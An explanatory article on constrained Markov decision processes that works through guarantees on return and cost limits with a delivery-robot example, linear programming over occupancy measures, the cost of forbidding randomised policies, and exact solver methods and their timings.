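# Formal guarantees on safety and return from planning algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes

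## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what would a guarantee about its policy say?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step an agent observes the current state, picks an action and collects a reward. The state then changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s, and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error) builds on it. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs. The agent must maximize its expected reward while keeping the expected total of each cost within a given limit.

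Constraints are usually added because some quantity matters and nobody wants to trade it freely against reward. In a wireless network example from *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a controller maximises throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the planning literature, describes advertisers and engineers maintaining bridges and wind turbines, all working within fixed budgets. It dates the study of constrained MDPs to at least the 1970s. In safety applications, the cost usually counts something bad, such as collisions.

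### The problem as a formula

A finite CMDP has these parts:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a), and costs c₁(s, a), …, cₘ(s, a) with limits d₁, …, dₘ;
- a starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states;
- a horizon T, which is the number of steps (possibly infinite), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies whatever happens at step t by γᵗ.

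A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. Once the policy is fixed, return and cost are expected values:

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] and Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to T − 1.

The CMDP problem is then to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

A policy is feasible if it meets every constraint, and R* is the best return of any feasible policy. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) states the problem in essentially this form but allows rewards and costs to have different discount factors. Other papers, including *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022), require a second reward to stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

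Discounting is questionable for safety costs because it gives later harm less weight. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a crash at the start, so a limit on discounted crashes does not limit the number of crashes. A finite horizon with γ = 1 avoids this problem, as does a limit on the long-run average cost per step, though a limit on the average does not bound the cost over any particular stretch of time.

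### A delivery robot

A robot has one parcel to deliver and a choice of two routes. The safe route earns 4 and never crashes. The fast route earns 10 and crashes with probability 0.2. Expected crashes may not exceed 0.1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, then

R = 4 + 6p and C = 0.2p.

Always going the safe way is feasible and earns 4. Always going the fast way earns 10, but its expected cost is 0.2, twice the limit. The largest feasible probability of going the fast way is p = 0.5, which gives an expected return of 7 and an expected cost of exactly 0.1. No feasible policy does better, so R* = 7.

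### Kinds of policy

A deterministic policy picks a single action in each situation, while a randomised one, like the coin toss, assigns probabilities to actions. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if it also depends on the past. Suppose the robot makes a delivery every day. "Fast with probability 0.5" is stationary and randomised. "Fast today if yesterday was safe, and safe today if yesterday was fast" is deterministic and history-dependent, and over an even number of days it reaches the same averages of 7 and 0.1.

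In an ordinary discounted MDP, a single deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains how constraints change this. Stationary policies still suffice in the discounted, infinite-horizon case, because for any history-dependent policy, some stationary randomised policy achieves the same expected reward and costs. (With a finite horizon, the policy may also have to depend on the time step.) Deterministic policies no longer suffice, as the robot example shows.

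The best policy from one starting point can also depend on how often the agent starts at others. Suppose the robot starts half its days at a depot whose only route is crash-free. The limit applies to the average over both starting points, so the robot may take the fast route on all the other days, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The necessary randomisation is small. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The robot has one constraint, and its policy uses one extra action because it mixes two actions in one state.

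### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

A planning algorithm may return a policy with a proof that the policy is safe and nearly optimal. Before relying on the proof, a reader needs to know which cost quantity it bounds, how close the return is to the best, with what confidence the guarantee holds, under which model, and for which policy.

A CMDP limits expected cost, which is an average over all possible outcomes, so every trip on the fast route adds 0.2 to it, even if the trip ends well. A chance constraint instead limits the probability that a run violates a limit to at most α, and a hard constraint must hold in every possible run. In a single delivery the expected number of crashes equals the probability of a crash, so the coin-tossing robot also satisfies a chance constraint of "no crash" with α = 0.1. A hard constraint of "no crash" allows only the safe route, which earns the robot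 4. De Nijs and colleagues think a limit in expectation suits quality of service, or an advertising budget that averages out over many repetitions, and they reserve hard limits for cases where exceeding the limit does significant harm, such as causing a blackout. By that test many safety limits ought to be hard, but planners often use expectations anyway, partly because they are much easier to compute with.

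The optimality gap is R* minus the policy's return, and a guarantee bounds it by ε, the permitted loss of return. For the robot, R* is 7, the best return of any feasible policy, not the 10 that the fast route earns. The gap can be negative if the guarantee also tolerates a small excess of cost. For example, a robot that goes fast with probability 0.55 breaks the cost limit and earns 7.3, which is more than R*. An algorithm can also fall short of R* because it considers only deterministic policies. For a single delivery, the best feasible deterministic policy earns 4, so an algorithm that finds it is 3 short of R*.

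When the algorithm relies on random samples, its guarantee holds only with some confidence, failing with probability δ over the draw of those samples. Unlike α, which concerns the runs of a policy already in use, δ concerns whether the algorithm produced a policy of the promised kind at all. After an unlucky draw, the robot might take the fast route for every delivery from then on.

All the robot's figures also depend on the crash probability being 0.2. If it is actually 0.3, the same fair coin leads to 0.15 expected crashes. The proof is still correct for a crash probability of 0.2, but it doesn't apply to the real town.

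The last question, which policy the guarantee covers, is the easiest to overlook. Many CMDP algorithms work in rounds: they set a penalty on cost, compute a policy, adjust the penalty and repeat. For the robot, the resulting policies may well alternate between fast and safe. The classical theorems are about the average of these policies, which is optimal even though no single policy in the sequence is good. Lu and colleagues explain that the guarantee therefore covers a mixture policy, which someone deploys by storing all the intermediate policies and drawing one at random, and that any one of them may violate the constraints badly. If the robot's owner draws once and keeps that policy for a year, there is an even chance that the robot runs at 0.2 crashes per delivery throughout.

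Lu and colleagues tested this on a two-armed constrained bandit, which has one state and two actions, like the robot's problem. The policies of an established method kept oscillating, while their own method settled on a policy with no optimality gap and no constraint violation. Guarantees for the last policy computed are an active research topic. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, argue for them on the ground that deployment uses a single policy. To achieve such a guarantee, Lu and colleagues' fastest single-loop method needs a number of policy-gradient evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving ε multiplies that number by about eleven.

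A stronger guarantee would cover every policy the agent uses while learning, but its meaning depends on how violations are added up. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) sum the expected cost minus the limit over all episodes and count a negative total as zero. A robot that always goes fast for 50 episodes and always safe for the next 50 scores zero on this measure, although its expected cost was twice the limit in half the episodes. They also mention a stricter measure from earlier work, which adds up only the positive excesses and gives the same robot a score of 5.

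### Three guarantees for the robot

Under an exact guarantee, the returned policy has R(π) = R* and C(π) ≤ d. Under an approximate guarantee, it has R(π) ≥ R* − ε and C(π) ≤ d + η, where η is the permitted excess over the cost limit. Under a statistical guarantee, both of these inequalities hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For the robot, with ε = 0.3, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the guarantees are as follows.

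| Guarantee | What holds for the returned policy | Values of p that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | R = 7 and C ≤ 0.1 | p = 0.5 only |
| Approximate | R ≥ 6.7 and C ≤ 0.11 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Statistical | With probability at least 0.95 over the samples, R ≥ 6.7 and C ≤ 0.11 | 0.45 to 0.55, except after an unlucky draw |

An η of 0.01 is a tenth of the limit and permits one more crash per hundred deliveries than the problem allowed. Vaswani and colleagues therefore distinguish relaxed feasibility, where a small excess is acceptable, from strict feasibility, where η = 0 and the robot's range narrows to 0.45–0.5. Like Liu and colleagues, they use a single ε for both the loss of return and the excess cost, but they note that the two can differ. Keeping them separate seems better, since reward and cost rarely share a unit and a reader may care far more about one than the other. Vaswani and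 colleagues' algorithm also returns a mixture policy.

### Planning and learning

In planning, the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are inputs, so any error comes from the computation. Exact guarantees are possible in principle, and δ appears only if the algorithm draws random samples. In learning, the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, so some δ is unavoidable.

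Vaswani and colleagues make the intermediate assumption of a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses. Sampling from a simulator does no real harm, so only the final policy has to be safe. Threshold UCT, the algorithm of Kurečka and colleagues, also needs only a simulator, and it plans again before each action. Liu and colleagues don't assume a simulator. Their agent collects data by acting, so they have to count constraint violations during learning.

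### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

A common shortcut is to drop the limit and subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent then maximises R(π) − λC(π), where λ is a fixed price per unit of cost. This is an ordinary MDP and any standard solver can handle it. For the robot the penalised return is

4 + (6 − 0.2λ)p,

a straight line in p. If λ is below 30, the best choice is p = 1 and the robot breaks the limit. If λ is above 30, the best choice is p = 0 and the robot gives up 3 units of reward for safety that nobody required. At exactly 30, every p gives the same penalised return, and nothing singles out 0.5. The limit of 0.1 appears nowhere in the calculation. With a limit of 0.05 or 0.15 the switch would still come at 30.

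Other problems behave like the robot's, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why. A penalised MDP always has a deterministic solution, so when every deterministic policy falls short of R*, that solution cannot be optimal for the CMDP, even with the ideal penalty coefficient. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that the agent learns a policy that meets the requirements. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about deep learning, find the same pattern in a one-variable problem, where every coefficient below 1 breaks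 the limit and every coefficient above 1 over-satisfies it.

A correctly sized penalty can work when the best feasible policy is deterministic. If the robot had a third route that earned 7.5 and crashed with probability 0.1, that route would be the best feasible policy, and any λ between 25 and 35 would select it. But someone has to find that range, which depends on the transition probabilities, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out. In practice people search by trial and error. In a case that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding an acceptable coefficient took seven training runs. They also object that lowering a coefficient passes for routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from 0.1 to 0.15 is a visible change that others can contest. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences.

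Penalising only the excess over the limit is a different and sounder method. But, as *CSPO* (2026) explains, a smooth penalty usually matches the constrained problem only as its coefficient grows without bound, and a finite coefficient is enough only for certain non-smooth penalties under extra conditions. For the robot, a penalty of ρ times the squared excess leaves an excess of 15/ρ (for ρ of 150 or more), which shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero. A penalty of ρ times the excess itself gives exactly p = 0.5 for any ρ above 30. Unlike a penalty on every crash, a penalty on the excess depends on the policy's expected total cost, and no per-step reward reproduces it, so a standard MDP solver cannot optimise it directly.

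## What can be proved when the model is known and small enough to solve exactly?

When the transition probabilities are known and every state can be listed, a planner can use linear programming to compute a policy that meets every limit and has an optimality gap of zero. Linear programming maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A CMDP is not linear in the action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a state on day three involves products of the action probabilities from days one and two. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), the standard book on the subject, removes these products by changing the unknowns. It characterises the expected visit counts that policies can achieve, and the planner then optimises over those counts instead of over policies.

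### From policies to visit counts

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Some papers, including *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), multiply it by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1. Return and cost are weighted sums of the entries:

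R(π) = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) and Cᵢ(π) = Σ cᵢ(s, a) x(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

It follows that two policies with the same occupancies earn the same total reward under every reward function, as Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) point out in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. A CMDP solver can therefore ignore everything else about a policy.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, since an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the visits to s must satisfy the flow equation

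Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), where the last sum runs over all s′ and a′.

The left side counts the discounted visits to s. The right side counts the start and then every later arrival, which comes one step after a visit to some s′ and so carries one more factor of γ. Adding up the equations for all states shows that the occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ). The whole CMDP is now a linear program:

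- maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)
- subject to the flow equation for each state s,
- Σ cᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for each constraint i,
- and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action.

The planner recovers a policy from a solution by setting the probability of action a in state s to x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions.

Suppose the delivery robot makes one delivery a day forever, with γ = 0.9, and its discounted crashes may total at most 1. If every morning is alike whatever happened the day before, there is one state and one flow equation:

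x(safe) + x(fast) = 1 + 0.9 [x(safe) + x(fast)],

so the two occupancies sum to 10. The program maximises 4x(safe) + 10x(fast) subject to 0.2x(fast) ≤ 1. The limit allows x(fast) = 5, which leaves x(safe) = 5, and the return is 20 + 50 = 70. Normalising gives the fair coin again.

The answer is harder to guess with a second state, such as a workshop where the robot spends the whole day after a crash and earns nothing. The workshop's flow equation is x(repair) = 0.9 × 0.2 × x(fast), and substituting it into the equation for the depot gives 0.1x(safe) + 0.118x(fast) = 1. The limit still allows x(fast) = 5, but x(safe) falls to 4.1 and the return to 66.4. The optimal policy goes fast with probability 5/9.1, about 0.55. Choosing fast and safe with equal probability would still be feasible, but it would use only 92% of the permitted cost and earn 64.2.

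### Why the answer is exact

The linear program solves the CMDP only if its feasible points correspond to the feasible policies, which takes a proof in each direction.

Every feasible policy, including one that uses the entire history, gives a feasible point of the program. This is because the derivation of the flow equation relied on the next state depending only on the current state and action, and assumed nothing about how the policy picks its actions. The optimum of the program is therefore at least R*.

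Every feasible point also gives a feasible policy. Take any x that satisfies the program, let π be the policy that normalising produces, and write x(s) for the sum of x(s, a) over actions. In states where x(s) = 0, π may do anything. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the flow equations to show that x is the occupancy measure of π. Since x(s, a) = x(s)π(a | s), they become

x(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′) P_π(s | s′), summed over s′,

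where P_π(s | s′) is the chance that π moves the agent from s′ to s. The true visit counts of π satisfy the same equations, and the equations have only one solution. To see this, suppose that two solutions differed by z. Then z = γzP_π. Multiplying by P_π cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of z, so that sum is at most γ times itself and must be zero.

So π has exactly the return and costs that the program calculated, and the optimum of the program equals R*. In the notation for guarantees, ε, η and δ are all zero. If the program has no feasible point, no policy of any kind meets the limits, so tuning penalties cannot produce one. The argument also proves that stationary policies suffice, because π is stationary. These results assume exact arithmetic. If the solver rounds, the policy's costs can slightly exceed a limit.

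### Why K constraints need at most K extra actions

The bound on randomisation comes from counting variables. Adding one slack variable per limit, equal to the unused part of that limit, turns the K inequalities into equations, so a problem with n states has n + K equations. By a standard theorem, if this linear program has an optimum, it has a basic optimal solution, in which at most n + K variables are positive. Each state that the policy reaches has at least one action with positive occupancy. If the policy reaches all n states, these actions use n of the positive variables, leaving at most K for additional actions. If the policy never reaches some state, that state's equation contains no positive variables, so both the state and its equation can be left out of the count.

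If a policy leaves part of a limit unused, that unused part is a positive variable and takes up one of the K places, so only limits that the policy uses up can require randomisation. With a limit of 3 instead of 1, the robot would go fast every day at a cost of 2, without randomising. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same counting argument to a related problem, which uses a risk measure that averages over one tail of the reward distribution, and finds that an optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

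The theorem guarantees that a basic optimum exists, and the simplex method returns one. An interior-point method may instead return a combination of several optimal policies, which randomises more than necessary.

The robot can also randomise just once, by drawing a deterministic stationary policy and then following it. Denardo and colleagues describe the feasible region without the cost limits as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancy measures of these policies. They show that a problem with K constraints has an optimal mixture of at most K + 1 of them, which can be ordered so that each policy differs from the next in only one state.

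*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes another form of optimal policy, which randomises only during an initial period and then becomes deterministic and stationary. The robot can go fast for six days, go fast on the seventh with probability 0.59, and always go the safe way after that. The discounted number of fast trips is again 5 and the return again 70. This robot crashes about 1.3 times in total on average, whereas the robot that tosses a coin every morning crashes once every ten days on average, forever. The two policies are equally good in the CMDP because only discounted totals count.

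### How large a model can be

With n states and A actions in each, the program has nA variables, n flow equations and K limits. A finite horizon of T steps makes the program about T times larger because it needs a separate occupancy for each step, as in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

A finite discounted CMDP can be solved exactly in polynomial time, because it can be written as a linear program and any linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the number of bits needed to write it down. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds the requirement that the program be well-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the inputs should not flip the answer.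 This requirement is unnecessary for rational inputs and exact arithmetic, but it matters for solvers that work to a fixed precision.

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states can still be slow, because the number of states can be very large. People usually describe a problem by its variables, and each combination of their values is a separate state. A robot with 100 possible locations and 20 parcels, each either delivered or not, has 100 × 2²⁰ states, or about 105 million. Each further parcel doubles the number. When several robots plan jointly, the number of joint actions also grows exponentially, as de Nijs and colleagues note. Five robots with 100 possible locations each have ten billion joint positions, even without parcels.

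Timings on similar linear programs give a rough idea of how large a problem solvers can handle. *PDHG-Unrolled Learning-to-Optimize Method for Large-Scale Linear Programming* (2024) reports tests on PageRank problems, which rank web pages by how often a random surfer would visit them. These problems use an equation much like the flow equation, with one node per page.

| Nodes | Gurobi (best of three methods) | PDLP | The paper's own method |
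|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 s | 0.04 s | 0.01 s |
| 10,000 | 40.9 s | 1.1 s | 0.4 s |
| 100,000 | over 15,000 s | 71.3 s | 22.4 s |
| 1,000,000 | over 15,000 s | over 15,000 s | 4,508 s |

Gurobi is a commercial solver, and PDLP is a first-order method, which avoids factorising large matrices and approaches the optimum gradually. The comparison probably makes first-order methods look better than they are, since Gurobi ran on a single thread and without its usual simplification step. But a CMDP has several actions per state, so its program is larger than a PageRank program with one node per state. CMDPs with tens of thousands of states look manageable and those with a million look difficult, though a CMDP with a convenient structure could be solvable at much larger sizes.

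Solvers can handle larger models when there are no cost limits. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) handles models with over a million states in under a minute, even though it allows for uncertain transition probabilities and guarantees the precision of its answers. The machines and models differ, so the figures don't show how much a constraint slows solving. A solver for unconstrained problems can update one state at a time, while a cost limit ties all the states together. Methods for large CMDPs therefore replace the limits with penalties on cost.

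### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs finitely many states, discounting with a single factor, and limits that apply from a known starting distribution.

Much of the theory carries over to infinitely many states, but the exact computation does not. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), which covers continuous states, restates the result that for any policy, some stationary randomised policy has the same occupancy measure. For countably many states, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* also establishes that stationary policies are optimal, but the linear program then has infinitely many variables, so a solver can't be expected to finish it. The paper approximates it by finite programs whose values and policies converge to the optimum. Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and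 Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the optimal value of a finite model converges to that of the original, and needs an extra continuity condition to obtain nearly optimal policies. Convergence alone doesn't give an error bound ε for a particular grid, which someone about to deploy the policy would want.

Discounting made the solution of the flow equations unique. With γ = 1, a state that leads only back to itself has the equation x = x, which any number satisfies, so the program's solution can include reward from a state the agent never reaches. Occupancies can also be infinite. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, show that the program and the CMDP are still equivalent under additional technical hypotheses. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria*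 does so for costs that accumulate until the agent reaches a set of final states, provided that every step has a strictly positive cost. That condition makes sense because loops the agent never reaches then only add to the costs that the program minimises.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states the linear program for long-run averages in unichain models, where every stationary policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that without this condition, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that an optimal policy remains optimal from every later state it reaches.

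If reward and cost have different discount factors, each factor has its own occupancy measure, and both must normalise to the same policy, which is not a linear condition. Stationary policies can also fall far short of the optimum. Suppose the robot still discounts reward by 0.9 but discounts crashes by 0.99, because its owner cares about later crashes almost as much as early ones. An average of 0.1 crashes a day now corresponds to a limit of 10. The fair coin is still the best stationary policy and earns 70. But reward loses weight much faster than cost, so the robot does better by going fast early. The limit allows the fast route for 68 days and, with probability 0.97, on the 69th. If the robot takes the safe route from then on, it earns 99.96, almost as much as a robot with no crash limit.

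*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that when the objective adds up rewards with different discount factors, there may be no stationary policy within some fixed ε of the optimum, even in a finite model. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that a feasible problem with K constraints still has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary from some step onward. Before that step, the policy depends on time, and randomisation adds at most K extra actions in total. *Mixed Criteria* reduces the problem to one with a single discount factor by adding the time step to the state, but this makes the state space infinite. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives a practical algorithm for one discounted cost and one constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem of Feinberg's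 that even checking feasibility is NP-hard with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, all discounted differently. Cutting the horizon at T steps makes the problem a linear program again, because each step then has its own occupancies, which can be given any weights. The error shrinks geometrically with T, although slowly for a discount factor such as 0.99.

Because the starting distribution μ appears in the flow equations, changing μ can also make a feasible policy infeasible. One remedy is to require that the policy be feasible from every permitted start. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) applies this to swarms of vehicles, limiting the probability that a vehicle is in a given region at each step. For a single known start, these limits are linear in the time-indexed occupancies, and a linear program would find the exact optimum. The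 paper's algorithm instead computes one policy offline that stays within the limits from any starting distribution that satisfies them. This policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, only to have a return above a lower bound that the algorithm computes.

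## What is lost if the policy may not randomise?

Linear programming solves a small CMDP exactly, but the policy it finds may have to randomise in as many states as there are limits. Some users cannot accept a randomised policy. Schmalz and Trevizan (2024), in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, point out that aviation regulations may not permit random choices, that random decisions in medicine can raise ethical issues, and that cooperating agents are hard to coordinate when each one randomises. Randomising also weakens accountability, since an operator who has to explain a crash can hardly blame a random choice. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

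### How much return determinism costs

For a single delivery, the robot's return falls from 7 to 4, because only the safe route remains.

The loss from not randomising can be greater when there are two limits. In a toy problem from Schmalz and Trevizan, a traveller must get from A to B as cheaply as possible while using at most 5 units of fuel and 5 units of time on average.

| Option | Money | Fuel | Time |
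|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The best randomised policy goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. It spends 2.6 on average and uses 4.2 units of fuel and 5 of time. The best deterministic policy always takes the medium option and spends 7. In return for the extra money, every trip stays within both limits. Under the randomised policy no trip does, because each slow one takes too long and each fast one burns too much fuel. (In this example actions have certain outcomes. Where outcomes are random, a deterministic policy that meets a limit on average can still break it in a particular run.)

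Without the medium option, the same randomised policy would still be optimal, but no deterministic policy would be feasible. This cannot happen with a single cost limit, because minimising expected cost is an ordinary MDP. Some deterministic policy therefore attains the minimum, and it is feasible whenever any policy is.

Much of the loss can disappear if a deterministic policy may depend on the date. The robot that makes one delivery a day forever earns 70 with its fair coin and 40 if it always goes the safe way. It can instead follow a fixed timetable, going fast on the first six days and on the twelfth, and safe on all the others. This timetable leads to 0.9999 discounted crashes, just under the limit of 1, and earns 69.996. The robot could also go fast whenever the parcel's serial number is even. Whether that rule is acceptable depends on why someone wants a deterministic policy, because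 an auditor can replay it but other road users would find it no easier to predict than a coin.

### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

Suppose the robot passes three parcels in turn and can take or leave each one. Their values and weights are (60, 10), (100, 20) and (120, 30), and the expected load may not exceed 50. This is a CMDP with one state per parcel, two actions in each state, value as the reward and weight as the cost. A deterministic policy is a choice of parcels, and remembering the past doesn't help it, because nothing random happens. The best choice is the second and third parcels, which are worth 220 and weigh exactly 50.

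A randomised policy earns more on average. It always takes the first two parcels and takes the third with probability 2/3, for an expected value of 160 + 80 = 240 and an expected weight of 30 + 20 = 50. However, the robot carries a weight of 60 in two runs out of three.

Choosing the parcels is a knapsack problem, which McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, writes as a CMDP in the same way. A knapsack problem with n items becomes a CMDP with n states. Because the knapsack problem is NP-hard, so is finding the best deterministic policy. The best randomised policy is easy to find. The robot sorts the parcels by value per unit of weight (6, 5 and 4 here), takes them in that order until one no longer fits, and randomises whether to take that one.

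Solving the problem with randomisation allowed and then removing the randomisation does not give the best deterministic policy. In this example, the robot would leave the third parcel and earn 160 instead of 220. Adding a penalty for weight also fails. The robot takes all three parcels if the penalty is below 4 per unit and leaves the third if it is above 4, so no penalty makes it take only the second and third.

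In knapsack problems, forbidding randomisation loses at most the value of one item, because an optimal randomised policy needs to randomise over only one. With a thousand parcels of similar value, half of which fit, that is about 0.2% of the return. The loss can be much larger in a general CMDP, because the agent may return every day to the state where its policy randomises. The daily robot has only one state, and its return falls from 70 to 40 if its policy must be both deterministic and stationary.

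With a second constraint, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is hard. For example, if a load must weigh at most 50 and be worth at least 220, finding a feasible policy means solving a knapsack problem.

Finding the best stationary deterministic policy is harder still. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, shows that for constrained discounted problems this task includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem as a special case. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a graph has a cycle that visits every vertex exactly once.

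An agent travels by road between ten towns, with γ = 0.9. It starts in its home town and receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 whenever it is there. A stationary deterministic policy picks one road out of each town, so the agent either never returns home and earns 1, or returns every k steps and earns 1/(1 − 0.9ᵏ). If the cost limit is set to the value for k = 10, about 1.54, shorter loops exceed it. A feasible policy then earns 1.54 if it is a tour of all ten towns and 1 otherwise, so any algorithm that came within 20% of the best return would also determine whether such a tour exists. The same argument works for n towns with γ = 1 − 1/n, so finding even a rough approximation to the best stationary deterministic policy is NP-hard.

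### Exact methods and the sizes they reach

Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, reduce the problem to a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state and action gets a switch Δ(s, a) that is either 0 or 1. The program keeps the occupancies x(s, a) and all their constraints, and adds two more:

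- Σₐ Δ(s, a) ≤ 1 for each state s,
- x(s, a) ≤ M Δ(s, a) for each state and action, where M is a constant at least as large as any occupancy.

The policy can use an action only if that action's switch is on, and each state has at most one switch on. For the daily robot, the occupancies sum to 10, so M = 10 is large enough. Switching on the fast route forces x(fast) = 10, but the crash limit allows only 5. The robot must therefore take the safe route every time, which gives x(safe) = 10 and a return of 40.

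Solvers usually first let the switches take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the return. They then fix switches one by one and discard every branch whose bound is no higher than the return of the best policy found so far. This can take exponential time, but a solver that stops early still gives a limit on how far its policy's return could be below that of the best deterministic policy.

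Choosing M is harder in a stochastic shortest-path problem, where the agent incurs undiscounted costs until it reaches a goal. A policy can repeat a loop many times, so the occupancies have no obvious upper bound. If M is too small, the program may exclude the best policy or appear infeasible. If M is too large, rounding makes randomisation possible again. For example, if a solver accepts 0.000001 as zero and M is ten million, an action that is supposed to be switched off could still have an occupancy of up to 10.

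Schmalz and Trevizan prove that M never needs to exceed (1/p)ⁿ, where p is the smallest positive transition probability and n is the number of non-goal states. This bound is tight in the worst case but too large to be useful in practice, since 30 states and p = 0.5 give about a billion. Any feasible policy the solver finds gives a better bound. If that policy has cost U and every action costs at least g, the best policy takes at most U/g actions on average, so M = U/g is large enough. Some solvers can also directly enforce that at most one variable in a set is non-zero, without using M.

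A mixed-integer program lists every state, which limits the size of problem it can handle. Search methods are meant to examine only the states that a good policy might reach. A 2023 method by Hong and Williams first finds the best Lagrange multiplier for each cost, which gives a dual bound. It then goes through the deterministic policies in decreasing order of penalised return, and stops when the bound on the remaining policies is no higher than the return of the best feasible policy found so far. For the three parcels, the best multiplier is 4 and the dual bound is 240. The first two loads on the list are the first and second parcels, worth 160, and all three parcels, which are too heavy. The bound then falls to 220 for the next four loads, which are tied and include the best load. The method stops after at most six of the eight loads. In larger problems, the list can be far too long to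 work through.

Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm, i2-dual-det, begins with a mixed-integer program that contains only the initial state. It treats unexplored states as goals and gives each an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. After solving the program, it adds the unexplored states that the resulting policy reaches and solves again. Once the policy reaches no unexplored states, it is optimal, because the estimates never overstate the cost of the alternatives.

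The experiments used 30 instances of each problem, and each method had 30 minutes, 4 GB of memory and one processor core per instance. The table gives the number of instances each method solved and its mean time on those instances. For i2-dual-det, it reports the version that did better on most problems.

| Problem | Mixed-integer program | Hong and Williams | i2-dual-det |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone rescue on a 5 × 5 grid, 1 limit | 0 | 30 (229 s) | 0 |
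| Stacking 8 explosive blocks, 1 limit | 0 | 30 (2 s) | 30 (35 s) |
| Printing 4 pages on an unreliable printer, 2 limits | 0 | 0 | 30 (17 s) |
| Driving 4 towns' distance with flat tyres, 2 limits | 30 (372 s) | 30 (349 s) | 30 (30 s) |
| The same with 4 limits | 30 (583 s) | 0 | 30 (45 s) |
| Driving 6 towns' distance, 6 limits | 0 | 0 | 28 (1,282 s) |

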